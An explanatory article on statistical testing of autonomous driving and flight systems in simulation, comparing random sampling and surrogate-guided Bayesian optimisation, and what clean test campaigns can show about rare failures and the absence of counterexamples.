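# Random sampling and surrogate-guided search for rare failures in simulation: what each can show about the absence of counterexamples

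## The testing problem and the claims a test campaign can make

Simulation-based testing runs an autonomous system, such as a driving program or an aircraft's collision-avoidance logic, in a computer model of its surroundings to find where it violates its safety requirements. Engineers rely on it because road and flight tests are slow and can be dangerous, and because the software is often too complex for a mathematical proof. Mature systems fail rarely, so a campaign of thousands of simulations may find no failures. An overview of testing algorithms from the Stanford AI Lab lists how sure a tester can then be that the system is safe among the questions that still need work. Much depends on whether the tester drew the simulated conditions at random or chose each one using a fast statistical model fitted to the earlier results.

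### The simulator as a function

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensor data to determine when a car should brake for an obstacle. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated a car with such a system, using a neural network to process its camera images. They varied the initial speed from 0 to 40 mph, the initial distance to a stationary vehicle from 0 to 60 metres, and the picture the camera received. Ranges like these make up the *input space*, the declared set of conditions (speeds, positions, sensor errors, weather) that the tester can give the simulator. Each point in the input space is one complete choice of conditions, such as 25 mph, 40 metres and a particular picture.

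Each simulation returns a *robustness value*, a number that is positive if the system met the safety requirement and zero or negative if it did not. A larger margin gives a larger value. If the requirement is that the distance to the obstacle always stay above zero, the natural choice is the smallest distance reached during the run. At 25 mph and 40 metres, with a picture in which the network overlooked the vehicle ahead, Dreossi and colleagues obtained −24.60. That point is a *counterexample*, an input at which the system violates the requirement. At 28 mph and 50 metres the car avoided the collision, with a value of 9.93. The result also depended on the picture. At 27 mph and 45 metres the value was −23.86 with the other vehicle in the middle of the road and 9.09 with it further to the side, so tests that didn't vary the picture could have missed the failure entirely.

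Requirements with several parts also reduce to one number. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness value is the smaller of the two margins; if either suffices, it is the larger. For "always" it is the smallest margin over time, and for "eventually" the largest. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is under 30%. Its robustness value is the larger of (battery level − 0.3) and (3 − height). At 25% battery and 4 metres, the value is the larger of −0.05 and −1, which is −0.05. The sign correctly shows a violation, but the size looks like a near miss although the aircraft is a full metre too high. The size of a margin depends on its units, so only the sign can safely be compared between requirements.

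A near miss can also be real. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Seven throttle settings and three brake settings determine the driver's behaviour over the run. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a robustness value of +0.42, while full throttle at all seven gives −0.21, which is a counterexample.

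To the tester, the simulator is a function f that takes a point x of the input space and returns a robustness value f(x). The tester can evaluate f at any point by running one simulation, but has no formula for it. If the simulation involves chance events, the tester can count them among the inputs, so that the same point always gives the same value. For example, Ghosh and colleagues let a car's reading of an obstacle's position be off by up to 10% at each of 100 time steps, and used the hundred readings as the hundred coordinates of the input space.

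Such tests support claims only about the simulator and the declared input space. This restriction matters because results can change with the simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios for one driving program in a detailed simulator and a simplified one, and the two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in only 78.5% of them.

### Failure probability and failure volume

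Some points in the input space occur daily in use, while others almost never do. The *operational distribution* is the probability distribution that describes how often each point is expected to occur. The *failure probability* is the probability that a point drawn from this distribution is a counterexample. The *failure volume* is the share of the input space made up of counterexamples, with all points weighted equally. The failure probability and the failure volume are equal when the operational distribution is uniform, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

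Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show how much a failure probability depends on the choice of distribution. They tested an emergency brake in 200,000 random encounters with a braking vehicle ahead, drawing each quantity independently and uniformly from a declared range, such as 3 to 30 km/h for the car's own speed and 0.5 to 15 metres for the gap. The system gave no brake command in 75 of the 140,292 collisions that braking could have avoided, about one in 1,900. Only 18 of the 200,000 encounters would have ended without a collision if the car had never braked. Real traffic is not like that, so the miss rate is much closer to a failure volume than to a failure probability in traffic. All 75 misses were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. In a city where traffic often queues, such approaches might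 be common, and the same software would then have a higher failure probability.

### Three claims

The first claim a campaign can support is that a counterexample exists. One failing simulation is enough to show this, because the tester can report the point and anyone with the same simulator can rerun it. The search for such a point is called *falsification*. It usually works by minimising the robustness value, since a violation may lie near points where that value is small and positive. Many falsification methods use a *surrogate*, a fast model fitted to the simulations already run, to predict the robustness value at untested points. For example, in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) repeatedly refit a surrogate to new results and use it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability.

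A *rarity claim* is a statement, with a given confidence, that the failure probability is at most some number. The probability is defined over an operational distribution, and the claim can be true even if counterexamples exist. Whether that is acceptable depends on exposure. If the failure probability is one in a million and a fleet meets ten million such situations a day, the fleet will fail about ten times a day.

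An *absence claim* states that the input space contains no counterexample. It needs no operational distribution, because it covers every point, however unlikely, but it is far harder to establish. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defines the task as showing that every behaviour of the system has a positive robustness value, notes that no algorithm can do this in general, and turns to falsification instead. Methods that use the system's internals can sometimes prove absence. When testers see only inputs and outputs, the number of simulations needed may be prohibitively large or even infinite, as Corso, Moss and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

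*Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes much the same division, placing falsification and failure probability estimation under sampling methods and reachability analysis under formal methods. The distinction between absence and rarity is older. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) presented a theory of when tests make a program's correctness probable, and distinguished it from forecasts based on sampling an "operational distribution". In practice the two are easy to confuse. Corso and colleagues allow a tester to deem a system safe either when an adequate exploration has found no failure or when the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The second criterion is a rarity claim, while the first resembles an absence claim, but how well it supports one depends on what "adequate" means.

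A failure probability of zero does not imply that there are no counterexamples. Suppose the input space consists of two independent speeds, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and uniformly distributed. The braking software divides by their difference and crashes when they are equal. The counterexamples then form the diagonal of a square. There are infinitely many of them, but a diagonal has no area, so the failure probability and the failure volume are both zero. (On a real computer the probability is tiny but not zero. If the random numbers are multiples of 2^−53, as is common, the two speeds coincide about once in 9 × 10^15 draws.) A more ordinary case is an input space that includes speeds up to 40 mph with an operational distribution that stops at 30. A failure that occurs only above 35 mph then has a failure probability of zero but a sizeable failure volume. Conversely, if there is no counterexample,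 the failure probability is zero under every distribution.

### Two readings of "with 95% probability"

Rarity and absence claims usually come with a percentage attached, and the same percentage can mean two different things.

On one reading of "with 95% probability", the system is fixed and only the choice of tests is random. The probability then describes the method. If the tester repeated the campaign many times with fresh random draws, the statement it produced would be true in at least 95% of the campaigns. On the other reading, the test results are known and the uncertainty is about the function f. A model assigns a weight to each function it allows, and the tester updates these weights using the data. The phrase then means that functions with the stated property carry 95% of the weight.

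A simple example shows the difference between the two readings. Suppose a system is either type A, which never fails, or type B, which fails on 30% of inputs, and ten random tests all pass. A type B system would pass all ten with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The first reading is about error rates. A tester who declares "not type B" after ten passes will be wrong in 2.8% of campaigns on type B systems and in none on type A, however common each type is. The second reading gives the probability that this system is type B, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. After the same ten passes, a tester who initially thought the two types equally likely should give type B a probability of 2.7%, while one who was initially 99% sure of type B should still give it 74%.

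Published formulas do not always distinguish the readings. For a campaign of N random tests without a failure, Corso and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that the failure probability is p₀ or more. But they use Hoeffding's inequality, which belongs to the first reading. Under that reading, the failure probability is a fixed number, so no probability can be assigned to its value. The inequality instead limits the chance of seeing no failures in N tests if the failure probability is p₀ or more. Corso and colleagues do contrast this approach with a Bayesian one, in which the tester updates a belief about the failure probability, but their formula as printed is easy to read as Bayesian.

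Using a surrogate does not determine which reading of probability applies. Ghosh and colleagues build their surrogate by treating the unknown function values as random variables, which is the second reading. However, their theorem about verified systems treats the function as fixed, assumes a limit on how irregular it can be, and derives its probability from measurement noise. The theorem therefore belongs to the first reading, even though the tests are no longer random draws. Only the second reading allows a claim that a particular system is 95% likely to be free of counterexamples, and the reliability of that figure depends on the prior probabilities assumed in the model.

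### A sloping failure and an isolated one

Two invented systems allow a numerical comparison of the methods. Both have the unit square as their input space, with a uniform operational distribution, and both fail only inside a single disc of area 10^−6. The disc lies well away from the edges, at a location the tester does not know. Its radius is √(10^−6/π), or about 0.000564. Since the distribution is uniform, the failure probability equals the failure volume, 10^−6. If the axes are speed and starting distance in the braking test, the car fails only within about 0.02 mph and 3.4 centimetres of one particular combination.

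In the SLOPING version the robustness value is

f(x) = min(1, 10(d − 0.000564)),

where d is the distance from x to the disc's centre. Over most of the square f equals 1. From a distance of about 0.1006 inwards it falls steadily, by 10 per unit of distance. At d = 0.05 it is 0.49, at the edge of the disc it is 0, and at the centre it is −0.0056. The region where f lies below 1 covers about 3.2% of the square, nearly 32,000 times the area of the disc, and every simulation inside it returns a value that hints at trouble nearby.

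In the ISOLATED version, f equals 1 everywhere outside the disc and drops to a negative value inside it. Until a test lands in the disc, every simulation returns 1, just as it would for a system with no failures.

| | SLOPING | ISOLATED |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10^−6 | 10^−6 |
| Share of the square where f is below 1 | about 3.2% | 0.0001% |
| Value just outside the disc | just above 0 | 1 |

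An isolated failure is an extreme case, but yes-or-no decisions inside a system can produce something like it. When Dreossi and colleagues tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on 1,000 combinations of vehicle position and picture brightness, they found a lone misclassification surrounded by correct answers. It caused no harm in the braking test because the vehicle in that picture was less than 5 metres away, and the software relied on the camera only beyond 30 metres. In their second test, where a car had to brake for a cow, they again found one misclassification apart from the main cluster. Most of the misclassified pictures they then simulated led to a collision.

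## What a random sample without failures establishes

The most direct way to test a system like SLOPING or ISOLATED is to draw points at random from the operational distribution, simulate each one and count the failures. If there are none, the tester can claim that failures are rare, using a formula that holds for every system, however irregular.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure probability. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester picks a tolerated error rate δ, often 5%, and rejects every value of p for which a clean sample would have had a probability below δ. The remaining values satisfy (1 − p)^n ≥ δ. Solving for p gives

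p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n),

and the tester can state this bound with confidence 1 − δ. With δ at 5%, the statement is false in at most 5% of campaigns.

At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is slightly cautious. After 10 tests without failures it gives 30%, where the exact limit is 25.9%, and after 1,000 it gives 0.3%, where the exact limit is 0.2991%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

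| Claim about the failure probability | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| at most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| at most 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The formula does not include the number of inputs, because each test contributes only a pass or a fail. A sample of 2,995 tests without a failure supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 both for a braking test with a speed, a distance and a picture and for the hundred sensor readings of Ghosh and colleagues. Hoeffding's inequality, which Corso and colleagues use for the same purpose, is valid but far weaker here. After the same 2,995 tests, it limits the failure probability only to about 1 in 45.

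SLOPING and ISOLATED each fail on one input in a million, so 3,000 random tests of either will all pass with probability (1 − 10^−6)^3000, or 99.7%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 3 million random tests.

### Where the premises fail

Multiplying n probabilities together is correct only if the draws are independent. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 simulations made up of 30 near-copies of each of 100 random scenarios. In the worst case, every copy repeats the result of its original, and the simulations support a bound of 3% instead of 0.1%. Data from continuous driving inherently has this problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) analyse a safety monitor that makes successive decisions during a journey, and they concede that these decisions are at best approximately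 independent. A surrogate-guided search violates independence completely because each test depends on earlier results, so 3,000 failure-free simulations selected by a surrogate do not support the 0.1% bound.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. If no condition is more than M times as common in use as in the tests, the bound for real use is M times as large. If slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, the weak spot that Pan and colleagues found, were 20 times as common in a city as in the tests, 2,995 clean tests would support only a bound of 1 in 50 there. They would support no bound for conditions that occur in use but never in the tests. Importance sampling deliberately draws from a different distribution and corrects for the difference by reweighting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call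 it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another.

The number of possible scenarios has no effect on the bound. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is therefore wrong to use the huge and perhaps infinite number of scenarios a vehicle can meet as grounds for claiming that random testing cannot give sufficient evidence, even with a very large number of simulated miles. It argues more convincingly that manufacturers who cite simulated miles must explain how those miles correspond to real driving. Without that link, the bound is sound but applies only to the probability of failure in simulation.

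Stopping rules cause subtler errors. While every test is clean, the tester may stop at any point and state the bound for that number of tests, because the statement is false only if a bad system has survived a run that it had less than a 5% chance of surviving. The risk of error grows if the tester changes the plan after a failure. Claiming "at most 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests if the plan allows no failures, and 4,742 if it allows one from the start. Suppose the tester plans for 2,995 clean tests, sees one failure, leaves the software alone and extends the campaign to 4,742. This two-stage procedure clears a system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 inputs 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If the tester instead discards unsuccessful campaigns and makes up to 14 attempts at a clean run of 2,995, the same system passes 51% of the time.

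Finally, the bound depends on failures being recognised when they happen. If the checking program catches only half of all violations, the bound doubles. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that fast computers have made very long simulated test campaigns feasible, and that doubts about the test harness and the checker therefore matter more. More tests cannot remove these doubts, because a faulty harness that always reports a pass will do so however many tests are run.

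### Why a fix restarts the count

When a test fails, developers normally repair the software. The repaired program is a different function f with its own failure probability, so the tests that the old version passed don't count as tests of the new one. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a repair can introduce a new fault and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

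The zero-failure bound requires new random tests, drawn after the last change to the system. As an extreme case, suppose a system fails on 1% of inputs, so that 3,000 random tests reveal about 30 failures. A developer then adds an exception for each failure that corrects the behaviour at exactly that point. All 3,000 tests now pass, but the failure probability is still 1%, and 3,000 new random tests would reveal about 30 new failures. Real repairs also correct the behaviour at other inputs, but the tests that guided a repair cannot measure how far the correction extends. Rerunning those tests is still useful for checking that the repair broke nothing they cover.

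### The infeasibility arguments

The strictest requirements call for enormous samples. The most frequently quoted requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend this number as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to measure such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 during a 10-hour mission, or about once in 10^10 hours. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units in parallel.

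They also considered whether finding and fixing faults one by one could reach the target faster. In an earlier NASA experiment, six stages of debugging had reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. The faults that remain after each repair are the ones that cause failures least often, so each further improvement takes more testing than the one before.

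Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time. They calculated that a system with one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and they expected that checking the answers would make a test slower than real operation. That part of their argument is now dated. The zero-failure bound requires about 3 × 10^10 hours without failure for this system at 95% confidence. If 100,000 simulators each ran at 100 times real speed, they would cover those hours in about four months. The obstacles would then be the cost of computing and, above all, whether anyone can trust the simulator, the checker and the assumed distribution to one part in a billion.

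Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t without failure. To give the same odds to another 10^9 hours, the observer must first see 10^9 hours without failure. Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be claimed, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In 2011 the two rejected that reading and said the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its highest safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

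*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, brought the argument to a wider public by applying the zero-failure bound to road tests of self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would need only a few million miles without one.

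Fleets have since grown beyond what the report assumed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Waymo published safety figures for 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), almost the same as RAND's 275 million. The mileage alone does not establish the RAND claim, which also requires that none of those miles involved a death and that the software and driving conditions stayed the same throughout. The last condition is the hardest to meet because developers update such vehicles continually.

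The calculation is still useful as an upper limit on what the evidence can support. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the RAND problem argued for checking a safety claim under the best possible conditions, where nothing changes and all the evidence is relevant. The researcher's reason was that a claim that fails even under those conditions is overoptimistic.

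### Belief in absence after clean tests

To say how probable it is that a particular system is free of failures, the tester must start with a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of p, and update it. Suppose only two values are possible, 0 and one in a million, and the tester considers them equally likely. After n clean tests the probability that p is 0 is

1 / (1 + (1 − 10^−6)^n).

For 3,000 tests this is 50.1%. The tests have taught the tester almost nothing, because a system with the rare failure would have passed them too. After 3 million tests it is 95%. (Strictly, this is belief in a failure probability of zero, which a system with isolated counterexamples can also have.)

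A different prior changes the answer drastically. If half the weight stays on p = 0 but the other half is spread evenly over all values from 0 to 1, the same 3,000 clean tests raise the probability of p = 0 to 99.97%. The percentage is so high mostly because this prior makes a very rare failure almost impossible from the start. Only a thousandth of the spread-out half lies below 1 in 1,000, where 3,000 tests could easily miss a failure.

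If the prior is purely continuous, no number of clean tests can justify any belief that p is exactly 0. Such a prior assigns probability to ranges of p and gives every single value, including 0, a probability of zero. Updating multiplies that zero by another number, so it stays zero. With a uniform prior, 3 million clean tests justify 95% belief that p is at most one in a million, but still no belief that it is 0. Any belief in exact absence must already be in the prior. Littlewood and Strigini call it the "probability of perfection" and suggest that careful development practices and proofs are evidence for it more than for any particular non-zero failure rate.

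### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the data contain no failures, the result depends largely on the choice of prior, and few testers can defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others, reduces this problem by having the tester state only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion.

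Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Before any road test, their assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its design goal of being at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that engineers could verify. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly on the design goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate, so the odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, an improvement by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving without a fatality. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs an improvement by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The RAND figure of 275 million lies between the two.

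Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but it cannot support a claim beyond what it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that no number of failure-free miles supports a failure rate below the original design goal, because the least favourable prior gives no probability to lower rates. The same limit applies to claims that failures are absent. If an assessor is 90% sure that p is 0 but has no justified belief about how the remaining 10% is distributed, the least favourable prior puts that 10% on a failure probability too small for any feasible test to reveal. The assessor's belief in absence then stays at 90% after any number of failure-free tests.

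Clean tests do improve the forecast for a limited future. After n clean tests, the same assessor can conclude that the next n will also be clean with a probability of at least 97.4%, whatever n is. Salako and Muhammad describe a deployment strategy by Bishop and colleagues that uses such forecasts. A small fleet operates first, and its safe operation justifies a forecast over a longer or larger exposure. For many decisions, such a forecast is more useful than a claim that no failures exist.

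Zhao and colleagues also use the method to calculate how many clean miles a car needs after a software change. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developers release version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor has only a comparison with A to go on and no direct belief about B. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Restarting the count after a fix is therefore the safe default, and a tester who wants to keep some of the old tests must justify a strong belief that the fix did no harm.

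Even when a sample contains no failures, a prior that is the least favourable for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can give overoptimistic results for another, such as confidence in a bound. Salako and Muhammad found that seemingly conservative treatment of failure records can also produce dangerously optimistic claims when the records do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. A sample without failures avoids this second problem because it has no failures to classify.

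### Does random testing give any guarantee?

Ghosh and colleagues argue for their surrogate method on the grounds that random sampling "does not provide any guarantees" and that a sample without counterexamples does not show that none exist. The second point is correct. However large n is, a system that fails each random test with probability 1/(1000n) will pass all n tests 99.9% of the time. No sample is large enough to rule out every such system unless the tester has separate grounds for believing that any failure that exists has at least some minimum probability.

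If its premises hold, a random sample without failures guarantees an upper limit on the failure probability at a known error rate. This requires fewer assumptions than most methods do, and none about how smooth or regular the robustness value is.

The bound ignores everything about a test except whether it passed. Among 3,000 random tests of SLOPING, about 95 would return a value below 1, and the lowest would typically be near 0.08. In ISOLATED, all 3,000 would almost certainly return exactly 1. The tester would report the same bound, at most 1 in 1,000, for both.

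## How a surrogate chooses the next simulation

A surrogate-guided search uses the size of each robustness value as well as its sign, so a low but passing result can lead the tester to simulate nearby points next. The usual method is *Bayesian optimisation*, which *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) calls the standard framework for functions that are expensive to evaluate. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, describe the cycle for falsification:

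1. Simulate a few random points and stop if one is a counterexample. Ramezani and colleagues start with twice as many points as there are inputs.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far. It gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every untested point.
3. Apply an acquisition rule to select the next point.
4. Simulate that point. Stop if it is a counterexample or if the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

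Steps 2 and 3 need no simulation, so their extra computation is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018), the method suits problems with fewer than 20 inputs and limits of a few hundred simulations. The computation needed to fit the process grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so fitting it to ten times as many takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

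### Predictions from a Gaussian process

Before any test, the tester assigns f(x) a normal distribution at every point x, with mean m and standard deviation s. The kernel sets how closely the values at two points x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the points and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which results stay similar. Two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length scales it is only 0.01.

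After n tests, the distribution at an untested point x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x)

Here y is the list of the n robustness values, and y − m is that list with the prior mean m subtracted from each value. The list c(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tested point. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of tested points, and K⁻¹ is its inverse. The product c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ is a list of n weights, one for each test. The prediction μ(x) is m plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and m. The variance starts at its prior value, k(x, x) = s², and the tests reduce it. If the simulator always returns the same value for the same input, the variance is zero at every tested point.

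Suppose a car brakes at a fixed distance from an obstacle. Only its speed varies, from 0 to 40 mph, and the robustness value is the gap in metres left when it stops. The tester sets m = 5, s = 4 and ℓ = 10 mph. The first two tests give gaps of 8 m at 20 mph and 3 m at 30 mph. For 40 mph, the formula gives the result at 30 mph a weight of 0.83 and the result at 20 mph a weight of −0.37, so the prediction is 5 + 0.83 × (3 − 5) − 0.37 × (8 − 5), or about 2.2. The negative weight extends the downward trend between the two tests. This effect fades with distance from the tests, and the prediction returns to 5.

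The results y appear in the first formula but not in the second, so for a fixed kernel the standard deviation depends on where the tests were run, not on what they returned. A result close to failure lowers the predictions around it but does not raise the standard deviation elsewhere.

The tester rarely knows m, s and ℓ, so usually estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable and repeating the estimate as new results arrive.

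### Two acquisition rules

The lower confidence bound rule selects the point x where μ(x) − βσ(x) is lowest. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced the version for finding a maximum, which selects the point with the highest upper confidence bound. A larger β favors *exploration*, testing where the standard deviation is high, over *exploitation*, testing where the prediction is already low.

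Expected improvement starts from the lowest value found so far, y*. A new test at x improves on it by y* − f(x) if that is positive and by nothing otherwise. The rule selects the point where the average improvement is largest, which is

EI(x) = (y* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (y* − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and φ(z) is its density at z. The first term grows when the prediction is low, and the second when the standard deviation is high. Expected improvement thus makes the same trade-off, but without a β for the tester to choose. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, points out that the rule is short-sighted: it treats every test as if it were the last.

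In the braking example y* is 3, and the candidates compare as follows.

| Speed | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.55 | 0.70 | 4.15 | 0.00 |
| 36 mph | 1.81 | 1.87 | −1.94 | 1.49 |
| 39 mph | 2.07 | 2.72 | −3.38 | 1.62 |
| 40 mph | 2.24 | 2.96 | −3.68 | 1.60 |

With β = 0, the first rule would select about 36 mph, where the prediction is lowest. With β = 2, it selects 40 mph, where the prediction is slightly higher but much less certain. Expected improvement selects about 39 mph. None of the rules would select 25 mph, which lies between two passing results.

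Ramezani and colleagues say the best value of β is an open question. They use a formula that raises β slowly, from about 0.6 at the tenth simulation to just under 1 at the thousandth. If β is too small, the search can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the lowest point, and if it is too large, the search runs simulations in regions where failure is unlikely. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes the same dilemma in tests of autonomous systems, where exploration alone may pick harmless scenarios and exploitation alone may find the same failure repeatedly.

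Some rules choose the next simulation partly at random. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, spread candidate points evenly over the input space and draw one with probability proportional to its predicted chance of failure. In the braking example that chance is 22% at 40 mph and 7% at 0 mph, so their rule would pick 40 mph about three times as often as 0 mph.

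### Requirements with several parts

A Gaussian process with a common kernel fits smooth functions best. The robustness value of a requirement built from "and" and "or" is a poor match because it is a minimum or maximum of several margins. Even if each margin is smooth, the robustness value has a kink wherever a different margin becomes the minimum or maximum.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid the kinks by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each margin. They write the requirement as a *parse tree*, a diagram with the margins at its ends and a minimum or maximum at each junction. For example, "if A or B holds, then C or D must hold" becomes max(min(−a, −b), max(c, d)), where a to d are the margins of A to D. In each cycle, their algorithm computes a lower confidence bound for every margin, combines the bounds using the tree and simulates the point where the combined bound is lowest. It then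 updates each process with the corresponding margin from that simulation.

In the quadcopter example, the robustness value is the larger of the battery and height margins. Suppose that at some untested point the battery process predicts −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the height process predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 2, the lower bounds are −0.09 and −0.3. The combined bound is the larger of these, −0.09. Because it is negative, a violation at this point is still plausible, even though the predictions alone give a robustness of 0.5.

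If each margin is above its lower bound, the margin of the whole requirement is above the combined bound, because lowering an input to a minimum or maximum can never raise the output. For a negated margin −a, the lower bound is the negative of the upper bound on a. Ghosh and colleagues also use the combined bound to declare a system verified, but this requires further assumptions.

One test of the idea used the function max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. Its lowest value, −0.057, lies at w ≈ 3.93, where the sine and cosine curves cross and the slope jumps from −0.71 to +0.71. Only about 1.6% of the interval gives a negative value, so a search has to sample close to this kink to find a counterexample.

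Each search began with five random points and ran for 50 cycles. With separate processes for sine and cosine, all 15 searches settled on the minimum within about five cycles. With a single process fitted to the combined function, the search typically took more than 35 cycles, and five of the 15 searches never reached the minimum. In one search that Ghosh and colleagues plotted, the single process fitted a smooth curve through the five initial points, and the true minimum lay outside its 95% band. The lower bound near the minimum was too high for the acquisition rule to select points there, and the search settled at a point with a positive value.

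A smooth kernel fits sine and cosine very well, so the comparison favours separate processes. Using separate processes also requires a simulator that reports every margin, while a single process needs only the final number. Separate processes don't help if a margin itself jumps, as a gear number does.

### Searching for a sloping and an isolated failure

As long as every test of SLOPING has returned 1, a process with m = 1 predicts 1 everywhere. Only the standard deviation varies, so the lower-confidence-bound rule picks points far from all earlier tests, which spreads the tests over the square. The slope covers about 3.2% of the square. Random sampling would take about 31 tests on average to reach it, and 95% of the time it would take no more than 93. An even spread is more dependable, because at least one test in an 8-by-8 grid of 64 must land on the slope.

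The first hit will typically be about 0.07 from the centre of the disc, with a value near 0.7. The process then predicts low values around that point, and the next tests go there. To land in the disc, the search has to reduce the distance from 0.07 to 0.000564, which takes about seven halvings. If each halving takes five tests, the descent takes 35. The whole search then needs about 70 simulations, where random testing needs a million on average. This is a rough estimate, but the advantage would still be enormous if the descent took ten times as long. (A tester who knew the formula for f could locate the centre from just three results on the slope, since each one reveals a distance.)

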